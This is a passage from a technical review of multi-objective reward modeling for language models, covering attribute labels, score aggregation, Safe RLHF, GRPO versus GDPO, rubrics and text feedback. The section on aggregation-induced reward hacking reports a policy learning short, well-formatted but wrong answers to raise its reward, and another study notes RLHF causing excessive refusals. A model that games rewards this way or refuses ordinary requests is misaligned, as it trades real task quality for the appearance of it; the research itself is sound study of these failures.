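The experiments are therefore better evidence for SMORM than the theorems are, but they don't show whether the benefit requires attribute labels. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, obtained similar gains from ordinary preferences. Their model, BNRM, describes each response by hidden, non-negative factors and multiplies each factor by a weight that is the same for all responses. Training pushes most of the factors and weights towards zero, so the model has to explain people's choices with a few of them. The factors have no names at first, so the researchers used GPT-5 to examine and name them.

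With Gemma 2B and 40,000 preference pairs, BNRM scored 72.5 on RewardBench, and SMORM scored 71.0 with the help of HelpSteer2's ratings. With 400,000 pairs, BNRM scored 73.2 and SMORM 72.8. These results suggest that a reward model can get much of the benefit without anyone paying for attribute labels. The gaps are too small to show that BNRM is better, since the two teams trained their models separately and their settings may differ. BNRM also reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12 on questions where the worse answer was deliberately longer.

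### What the labels cost

HelpSteer2 had at least three people rate each response on five attributes, so a pair of responses took at least 30 ratings. Having three people choose the better response would take only three judgements. The ratings cost less than ten times as much as the choices, because raters have to read both responses either way. If reading the prompt and both responses takes four minutes and each judgement takes half a minute, a choice takes each rater 4.5 minutes and a full set of ratings takes nine, so the same budget buys twice as many choices as sets of ratings.

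Quality control adds to the cost. HelpSteer2 discarded about half of its annotations, and Zhang and colleagues say its layers of human oversight would be hard to extend to larger datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 rated responses, while UltraFeedback, which relies on GPT-4, has 240,000.

None of these studies compares reward models at equal annotation cost. The SMORM experiments come closest to showing how many ordinary preferences attribute ratings are worth. The table gives RewardBench scores for reward models built on two language models.

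| Training data | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40,000 preference pairs | 64.2 | 68.5 |
| 400,000 preference pairs | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2's ratings | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback's ratings | 72.8 | 79.8 |

Adding HelpSteer2's roughly 20,000 carefully rated responses helped more than adding 360,000 preference pairs. The rated responses look like better value even if each costs several times as much as a pair. But the gain may have come from the quality of the labels rather than from having five per response. A fairer test would add only HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, or its preferences, to the same 40,000 pairs.

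A smaller experiment partly addresses this by training all three models on the same responses. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, a single-score model trained on choices derived from UltraFeedback's ratings scored 52.9, a multi-attribute model trained on the ratings themselves scored 50.0, and SMORM, trained on both, scored 56.4. The extra labels helped without any extra responses, although all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

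The 2026 comparison whose datasets were closest in size found no advantage for attribute ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* trained one version of its model on 284,000 responses with attribute ratings and another on 273,000 preference pairs. The attribute version averaged 65.1 across the benchmarks, and the preference version averaged 65.8. Each pair contains two responses, so the preference version was trained on nearly twice as many responses, but each rated response could carry several scores. The two datasets also came from different sources.

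The same team found that a model with 19 dimensions scored 63.9 on RewardBench's successor, while one with five dimensions and slightly less data scored 54.6. Some of the gap may come from more varied prompts and responses rather than the extra dimensions, because the 19 dimensions came from several datasets and the five all came from UltraFeedback.

If labels from AI systems are good enough, they could make the cost of extra dimensions almost irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues' results conflict on this. When they trained multi-attribute models without any preference pairs, Gemma 2B scored 55.8 with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated responses and 50.6 with UltraFeedback's 240,000 responses rated by GPT-4. They cite this as evidence for the value of human ratings. But Mistral 7B scored higher with GPT-4's ratings (76.3) than with the human ratings (66.0).

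## Turning several scores into one training update

A reward model with several outputs might give an answer 9 for correctness, 10 for length and 2 for humour. Training can only make that answer more or less likely, so the three scores have to be turned into a single update. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) report that the common practice is to combine the scores into one number, using weights that stay fixed or change during training. Some methods instead compute an update for each score and combine the updates, but the policy still changes in only one direction at a time. The rule for combining scores, or aggregation, therefore affects what the policy learns as much as the scores do.

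### Weighted sums and minimums

The three earlier answers to the same prompt, two extreme and one balanced, score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for correctness and humour on a scale from 0 to 1. No weighted sum of the two scores ranks the balanced answer first, but ranking the answers by the lower of their two scores does.

A policy can also choose between responses at random, which weakens the case for the balanced response. The table compares three policies, including one that chooses the first or second response with equal probability.

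| Policy | Average correctness | Average humour | Equally weighted sum | Average of each response's minimum | Minimum of the two averages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On average, the coin flip beats the balanced response on both qualities, so anyone who only cares about averages should prefer it. The balanced response is better only when each response has to be balanced. This is often true for an assistant, because with the coin flip, a user who asks one question gets either a dull answer or a wrong one and doesn't benefit from the average. To favour balanced responses, developers have to take the minimum score for each response before averaging, since averaging each quality first favours the coin flip.

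*ParetoHqD* (2025) describes the general version of this problem. The Pareto front is the set of options where no score can rise without another falling. If the front curves inwards, so that every compromise lies below the straight line between its two ends, a weighted sum of the scores can only reach those ends.

Using the minimum also has drawbacks. It needs scores on comparable scales, and it ignores improvements in anything but the lowest score, so (0.4, 0.9) is no better than (0.4, 0.4). With yes-or-no criteria, a response that misses one criterion scores the same as a response that misses them all. Other nonlinear rules can be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several with PPO because they could in theory reach the compromises that weighted sums miss. It reports practical failures, including updates too noisy for PPO's usual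 safeguards to control.

### Limits in place of weights

Developers may find it easier to set a limit on harm than to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a training method around such a limit. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data, where a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means safe.

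The goal was to maximize the average reward $R$ while keeping the average cost $C$ below a limit. To do this, the method trains the policy on

$$R - \lambda C$$

and adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ as it goes. When the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises. When the policy is safely within it, $\lambda$ falls. Suppose a detailed but harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a polite refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the harmful answer wins by 2 to 1.5. With $\lambda$ at 1, the refusal wins by 2 to 1. So the policy still trains on a weighted sum, but the developer sets the limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

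The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. In the first round, the team compared the method with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low penalties sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty, according to GPT-4. In principle, some fixed penalty should lead to the same trade-off, and the team tested nothing between 2 and 5, so the main benefit may be that developers don't have to search for the right penalty.

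Separating the questions also improved the labels. Crowdworkers agreed with each other about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when the team asked for one overall preference. Training on the overall preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less.

The limit applies to the average, however, so four answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 4. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every response, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that each response would meet it. They added an adjustable margin to make the average limit stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that even the average will meet the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*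 (2026) describes one successor that aims to meet the limit with high probability and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that weighted sums are wrong in principle for high-stakes cases, because they let a gain in one value make up for a loss in another. It recommends constraints or strict priorities instead. A limit on average harmfulness only partly answers this objection, because safe answers can still make up for harmful ones.

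### One policy for many weights

A developer who wants to offer several trade-offs could train a separate policy for each, but this quickly gets expensive. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single policy that takes the desired weights as part of its prompt. A prompt might begin with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for humour, followed by the user's question. During training, the weights vary from prompt to prompt, so the policy learns to adapt its answers to them. The team says this costs about as much as ordinary single-score training.

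Training on the weighted sum alone may not make the policy follow the weights. The team shows this with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. When they trained ordinary PPO agents on nine weightings, one activity dominated the results. This is to be expected, because if an hour of either activity earns the same before weighting, a weighting of 60 to 40 in favour of wood makes it best to gather wood all day.

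He and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the policy's average scores are too far from the requested weights. This oddly treats the weights as target scores. The penalty applies both above and below the target, so a policy asked for 0.7 and 0.3 could lose points for scoring 0.9 on both. But it did make the fisherman divide his time roughly as requested.

*MATO* (2026) compared several ways of steering a language model between helpfulness and humour, changing the weights in steps of 0.2. Methods that trained the model for different weights moved smoothly from one quality to the other. A model without such training gave good answers when the weights were written into its prompt, but changing them gave poor control over the balance. *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the trade-off a user requests from the weights that produce it in training,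 since the two can differ.

### How GRPO compares responses

Even with a fixed weighted sum, the training algorithm can change how much each score counts. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), especially for models that reason at length. PPO trains an extra network to predict how well the policy will do, and reinforces responses that beat the prediction. GRPO avoids the extra network by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing each with the group's average:

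$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the total reward of response $j$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $A_j$, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose two responses are each scored with two yes-or-no rewards, one for correctness and one for following the length limit. If the first response earns neither and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Each response's advantage is its total minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages stay the same. Training therefore favors the second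 response no more strongly for meeting both criteria than for meeting one.

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia proposed a fix in *GDPO*. They normalize each reward separately within the group, then add up the results. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add more rewards. The table leaves out that step, which doesn't change how the cases compare.

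| First response | Second response | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | One reward | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Neither | Both rewards | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Correct only | Short only | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The first two rows show where GDPO improves on GRPO. GRPO already preferred the right response in both cases, but it lost information about how much each prompt should count compared with others. The last row shows a limit that both methods share. A correct long answer and a wrong short one get the same advantage because the pushes toward correctness and brevity cancel out.

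Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO can handle some ties of this kind, but with equal weights it doesn't break the tie in their example. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. The normalized scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so each response's scores still add up to zero.

GDPO does separate some tied responses in larger groups. Suppose one of four responses is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and the last is neither correct nor short. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct response and 0.37 to each of the short ones, because correctness splits the group one to three, length splits it evenly, and dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to uneven splits. If two responses were correct but too long and only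 one was short but wrong, GDPO would give the short one the higher advantage. GDPO keeps more of the information in the scores than GRPO, but it does not identify which score matters more.

### Does normalizing separately help?

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. The first was tool calling, where a model has to choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. On average over five runs, GDPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a model twice the size, the gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The researchers also tried removing the standard deviation from GRPO's formula. This change distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained this way never produced the right format.

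In mathematics training, the model received rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The table shows results on AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
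| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO was better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, but neither method improved on the original models' AIME accuracy. Both made answers much shorter, and GDPO lost less accuracy in the process. On easier tests the two methods were often close, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. With two rewards in programming, GDPO's test pass rate was 1 to 3 percentage points higher. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

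Two other teams have since tested the idea, with mixed results. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained a model to describe images, rewarding accuracy, completeness and good writing. On a test of how correct and complete the descriptions were, the original model scored 43.3. Training with separate normalization raised this to 52.0, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 38.0. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models of four sizes to write code, and found almost no difference between the methods for three of the sizes. GDPO had a clear lead only with the largest model, averaging 48.9% to GRPO's 47.3%.

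Hu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to rewards having different scales. In one of their examples, a single reward with a wide range accounts for 91% of the quantity that GRPO uses to set the size of its updates, so the relationship between the other rewards hardly affects it. Their method changes only that quantity and keeps the summed reward. Within each group, it therefore updates the policy in the same direction as GRPO but by a different amount. It averaged 51.5% with the largest model, which suggests that the size of each update can matter as well as its direction.

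Changing the weights often had little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but the share of overlong answers barely moved. Keeping answers short is much easier than solving competition problems, so the model learned to do it even when length had less weight. The share of overlong answers clearly rose only when the weight on length was reduced to 0.25.

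It worked better to change the rule so that a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With this rule and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, finally exceeding the original model's accuracy. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### When valid rewards add up to a bad signal

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) describes what can happen when an easy reward dominates in this way. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards. A response earned one point for a correct answer, one for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, and up to one for staying within about 2,800 tokens.

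Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards, which make up the rest of the total, rose from a combined 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, because the policy had learned to write short, tidy answers that were mostly wrong.

Each reward measured what it was supposed to, since the format was correct and the answers were short. This differs from the goblin case, where the reward itself favoured something nobody wanted. Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to adding the rewards together. A sum gives the profiles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) the same score, an effect they call profile aliasing. It also gives a short, tidy, wrong answer 2 points and a long, untidy, correct one 1 point.

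A response that is correct, tidy and short still gets the most points, 3. The sum therefore ranks the best response first but doesn't guide the policy toward it. Abel and colleagues drew this distinction between defining a task and helping an agent learn it. Once nearly all responses in a group are short and wrong, there are few correct ones to reinforce. If all eight responses in a group have the same profile, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from these rewards.

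Lu and Jiang give a test for when this will happen. A small training step improves a quality if its score has a positive covariance with the combined score among the policy's current responses, meaning that responses with higher combined scores tend to score higher on that quality. If the correct responses are mostly long and untidy, correctness has a negative covariance with the combined score, and training makes the policy less accurate.

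One study tested nine ways of combining scores for accuracy, brevity and clarity in mathematics. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, eight of the nine improved brevity and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. With Qwen3-1.7B, seven of the nine improved all three qualities under the same procedure. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as on how the scores are combined.

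### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps the weighted sum but updates the weights during training. Each reward's weight is the product of three numbers, scaled so that the weights average 1. The first number is large when the reward's average is below that of the others, the second when the reward varies a lot compared with its average, and the third when the reward has stopped improving or is getting worse.

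Suppose all three rewards are yes-or-no, and their averages have recently held steady at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for both format and length. With the settings used for mathematics, the formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.73 and the other two about 0.14 each. A correct but long and untidy answer now scores 2.73, and the short, tidy, wrong one scores 0.27. The weight on accuracy falls as its average approaches the other two.

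The next table gives averages over three mathematics tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Equal fixed weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| | Format | 25.6 | 94.4 | 70.2 |
| | Length | 56.4 | 94.2 | 69.3 |
| | Average of the three | 46.0 | 75.4 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Accuracy | 8.5 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
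| | Format | 19.9 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| | Length | 68.5 | 97.8 | 97.1 |
| | Average of the three | 32.3 | 70.5 | 71.0 |

For Qwen3-4B, AMRP scored 23 points higher than fixed weights on accuracy but about 25 points lower on both format and length. Its average across the three measures, which the fixed weights optimized, was therefore lower, though most people would still prefer a model that solves the problems. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, and a response that reaches the 3,000-token limit before finishing loses the points for format as well as length. With DeepSeek-Math, the gain in accuracy was smaller, but the other two scores barely fell.

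AMRP also improved answers that have to cite their sources. Llama-3.1-8B's average score for correctness and citation quality was 75.6 with AMRP, up from 59.2 with fixed weights. For open-ended questions, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rise together, the gains were only about half a point. The reward model ArmoRM supplied both the training rewards and the test scores for these questions, so even those gains may not reflect better answers.

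The size of the mathematics result is uncertain because most of the figures come from single training runs and the AIME test has only 30 distinct problems. The main result is also the best of the AMRP settings tried. The others gave average accuracies between 54.5 and 60.7, and some settings fell slightly below the untrained model. Accuracy also depended on the training algorithm. With equal fixed weights, it was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO. AMRP raised the GDPO figure to 57.2 and the PPO figure to 57.8.

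A better choice of fixed weights might also have closed much of the gap. The team tried 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised accuracy to 45.9. But these weights still give a short, tidy, wrong answer 1.5 points, the same as a long, untidy, correct one. The team did not test fixed weights as uneven as those AMRP can produce, or Liu and colleagues' simpler rule of giving no credit for length unless the answer is correct.

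Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, interferes less, raising a quality's weight only when that quality's covariance with the training signal falls below a target. COVER's final accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% for fixed weights. Its accuracy still fell from its peak during training, but by 10 points instead of 15.

### Who sets the weights

Research on aggregation often takes the weights as given. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes they are known, and *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to design molecules, gives every reward a weight of 1 by default. Equal weights can still favor some qualities over others, depending on how the developer divided up the qualities being scored. If a developer scores style separately on tone, formatting and length but gives correctness a single score, style gets three times the weight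 of correctness.

Raters set the weights when they give a single overall verdict, as InstructGPT's contractors did, and ArmoRM's gate learns its weights from such verdicts. Developers then don't have to choose the weights themselves, but the weights also reflect whatever the raters overvalued, such as a confident tone.

Adaptive methods use training statistics to choose the weights. AMRP gives more weight to whatever is lagging, which makes sense in mathematics because the lagging quality was also the most important one. It could be a mistake elsewhere. For example, a model that gives legal advice probably shouldn't be trained to raise a low humour score. AMRP lets developers set lasting priorities that it then adjusts, but someone still has to choose them. Hu and colleagues likewise say that their method can't correct a badly chosen reward or weight.

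When a policy takes weights as input, users can choose the weights, but developers still decide which ones it is trained on. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the standard approach maximizes the average result over a range of possible weights. A policy can do well on that average and still serve people with unusual preferences badly. Users also shouldn't control every weight, since someone who wants help with a crime would set harmlessness to zero. Developers could sensibly set limits on harm, as in Safe RLHF, and let users trade off qualities such as humour and brevity within those limits.

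## Error labels, checklists and written critiques

Raters can be more specific than a set of scores allows if they mark errors in the text, check the response against a list written for that prompt, or write a critique. Scores of 4 for correctness and 8 for humour, for example, don't show which sentence was wrong or how to fix it.

### Marking the faulty sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of error labels in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They gave T5-large, a small language model, questions along with passages that contained the answers. Workers read one of the model's answers to each question and marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, as well as facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support. They also noted any important information the answer left out.

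The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives every clause +1 or −1, the factuality model does the same for every sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. Their weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. A true, relevant sentence with one clause gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, while a false but relevant one gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. PPO receives each reward at the end of the clause, sentence or answer it applies to, so a false third sentence doesn't lower the reward for the fourth.

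For comparison, the same workers judged which of four answers to each question were better overall, and the team trained an ordinary reward model on those choices. People then compared the two policies on 200 questions. They preferred the policy trained on error labels in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance.

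The results for specific errors were clearer. The policy trained on error labels made fewer errors of relevance and fact than the policy trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Training on preferences made irrelevance and repetition worse than they had been before that training.

The baseline was weak, though. Its ordinary reward model predicted workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model judged 70.9% of pairs correctly. Wu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the labels, since it is hard to say which of two long answers is better when they have different faults. Workers also agreed more about specific errors than about overall quality.

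Workers spent about six minutes per question on either kind of feedback, because they had to read four answers to compare them but only one to mark its errors. Few other studies compare the two kinds at roughly equal annotation time.

The three rewards also conflicted with one another. Removing the relevance reward made answers 76% longer, because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but also less factual and less complete.

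A second experiment tested the effect of location alone. The team trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward for the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. If $T_j$ is the toxicity after $j$ sentences, these rewards add up to

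$$(T_0 - T_1) + (T_1 - T_2) + \dots + (T_{n-1} - T_n) = T_0 - T_n$$

The sentence rewards add up to a total that depends only on the finished text, as the single reward does, so the two versions had essentially the same goal. But toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence, and only to 0.130 with a single reward. The classifier's sentence rewards added information about where the toxicity was, but no new kind of judgement.

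### Scoring against a checklist

A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt. During training, the policy writes several responses, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so prompts with long rubrics don't count for more than prompts with short ones.

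The table applies a made-up rubric to the two answers about ice. The rubric uses the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave to criteria they called essential, important, optional and pitfalls.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A (correct, dull) | Answer B (funny, wrong) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Says that ice is less dense than water | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses no more than two sentences | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Is entertaining | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
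| Avoids saying that ice floats because it is cold | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90** | **1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41** |

GRPO uses only these totals, so the policy still learns from a scalar reward. The rubric affects how the judge determines that reward.

Answer B gets most of its points for avoiding a mistake. A response that said nothing about ice floating would get the same 0.9 points. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) is mainly about judges also crediting content that isn't there. Its formula subtracts these 0.9 points from both the score and the maximum, so answer A gets (2.6 − 0.9) / 2.0 = 0.85 and answer B gets 0.15.

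Gunjal's team at Scale AI, a data company, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Language models wrote most of the rubrics. The next table gives scores on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test that grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge used to score responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Its own overall impression, from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
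| An overall comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Reference answers help with or without a rubric, so a fair comparison is between rows with the same access to them. Rubrics added 8.1 points without reference answers and 4.2 points with them. HealthBench uses rubrics, which may favour policies trained on them, but the researchers also tested science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam. On that exam, training with the best rubric method gave a score 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's overall impression.

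In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade from 1 to 10, rather than using the weighted sum. All three rubric scores in the table come from this version. In a related test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. The benefit therefore seems to come much more from telling the judge what to look for than from weighting and adding up the criteria. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than rubrics written for each prompt, which is evidence against using one list of dimensions for every request.

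### Do checklists beat reward models?

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested checklists on everyday requests in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The model first looked at responses of varying quality and then listed the ways they could fail.

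The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each request. The larger model gave each response a score from 0 to 100 on every item. Its scores varied, so each was an average of 25 attempts. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a certain word appeared, the program's result counted too. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and labelled the response with the higher weighted average as the winner. It then trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes winning responses more likely and losing ones less likely without a separate reward model.

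The team repeated the training with other ways of choosing the winner. The first two tests in the table measure the share of a request's requirements that a response meets. The last two measure how often a judge prefers the response over one from a version of GPT-4.

| How the winner was chosen | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
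| Skywork, a single-score reward model | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Large model, four fixed qualities | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Large model, one overall score | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Large model and programs, checklist | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all four scores. It also raised the average on a fifth test, IFEval, from 77.3 to 78.6, while every other method lowered it. The last two rows are the most informative to compare, because the same large model was the judge in both and the main difference was the checklist.

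The paper's title overstates its results. Checklists did best on requests with many explicit requirements, but Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval, which test more general requests. A request for a 200-word email that mentions three dates already contains nearly the whole checklist, whereas the qualities of a good conversation are harder to list.

Checklists written from the request alone, without looking at possible responses, helped much less and left the IFEval average slightly below its starting point. This fits Gunjal's finding about reference answers, since in both cases the checklist worked better when its writer had information beyond the request.

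The checklist scores also picked the better answer less often than either reward model on RewardBench overall. On reasoning questions, they scored 88.5%, compared with 98.1% for Skywork. Training on the checklist scores still produced a better policy on most tests. Much of the evidence about multi-score reward models comes from RewardBench, so small differences there may be weak evidence of which model would train the better policy.

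Rubrics can also help with problems that have checkable answers, because a pass or fail doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes one project in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. The resources needed for judging vary widely. Grading all 130,000 checklists took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, whereas a small run in *Autorubric* (2026), with 402 prompts and about seven expert-selected criteria for each, cost about $12 in judging fees.

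### Predicting text instead of a score

A checklist improves the judge's verdict, but the policy still receives only a score or a choice of the better response. Written feedback could give it more information, if there is a way to train on text. Nvidia got disappointing results when it trained a reward model on raters' written justifications, but other methods exist.

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2025) introduces a reward model that writes text instead of giving a score. The model trains on ordinary preference pairs and needs no written critiques. It learns to write the preferred response when given the rejected one, and to repeat the preferred response when given that instead.

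The method rewards a new response by comparing it with the reward model's output. Suppose the policy generates "Ice floats because it is denser than water" and the reward model would change "denser" to "less dense". The first five words match, so each gets +1. "Denser" gets −1. The reward model then predicts each later word from the policy's response up to that point. A match gets 0 and a mismatch gets −1, so "than" and "water" probably each get 0.

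The researchers tested this on safety and two kinds of summarization, using Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method had an average win rate of 76.9%. It also avoided the familiar problems of longer outputs and excessive refusals. Gemma's dialogue summaries grew from 147 to 162 tokens after ordinary RLHF, but only to 149 with the new method. On safety prompts, ordinary RLHF made the model refuse too much, and its helpfulness score fell from −3.45 to −9.57. With the new method, the score fell only to −4.14, and the answers were also safer.

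The researchers also tried giving the policy only the total of the rewards for individual words. In dialogue summarization, Gemma's win rate against the starting model was 80% with the total, 83% with separate rewards and 61% with ordinary RLHF. Most of that gain came from a better reward model and didn't require separate rewards. On safety, separate rewards mattered much more. With only the total, helpfulness fell to −9.16, almost as low as with ordinary RLHF.

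### Learning from a critique

A model can often correct its answer after reading a critique, but users want a good answer the first time, when there is no critique to read. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that simply rewarding a model over both attempts, before and after the critique, improved the second but did little for the first.

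One solution is to train the model to give the corrected answer straight away. The model answers, reads a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes that revision more likely as a response to the original prompt, without the critique. An earlier version of this method, from 2023, imitated only the successful revisions. Song's team also uses the failures. It scores each revision against the average of the first attempts:

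$$A = R(\text{revision}) - \text{mean } R(\text{first attempts})$$

If one in four first attempts is correct, a correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO would normally compare revisions with each other, but this fails when the critiques work well. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight revisions in a group will be correct about two-thirds of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that group, even if its first attempts are still mostly wrong.

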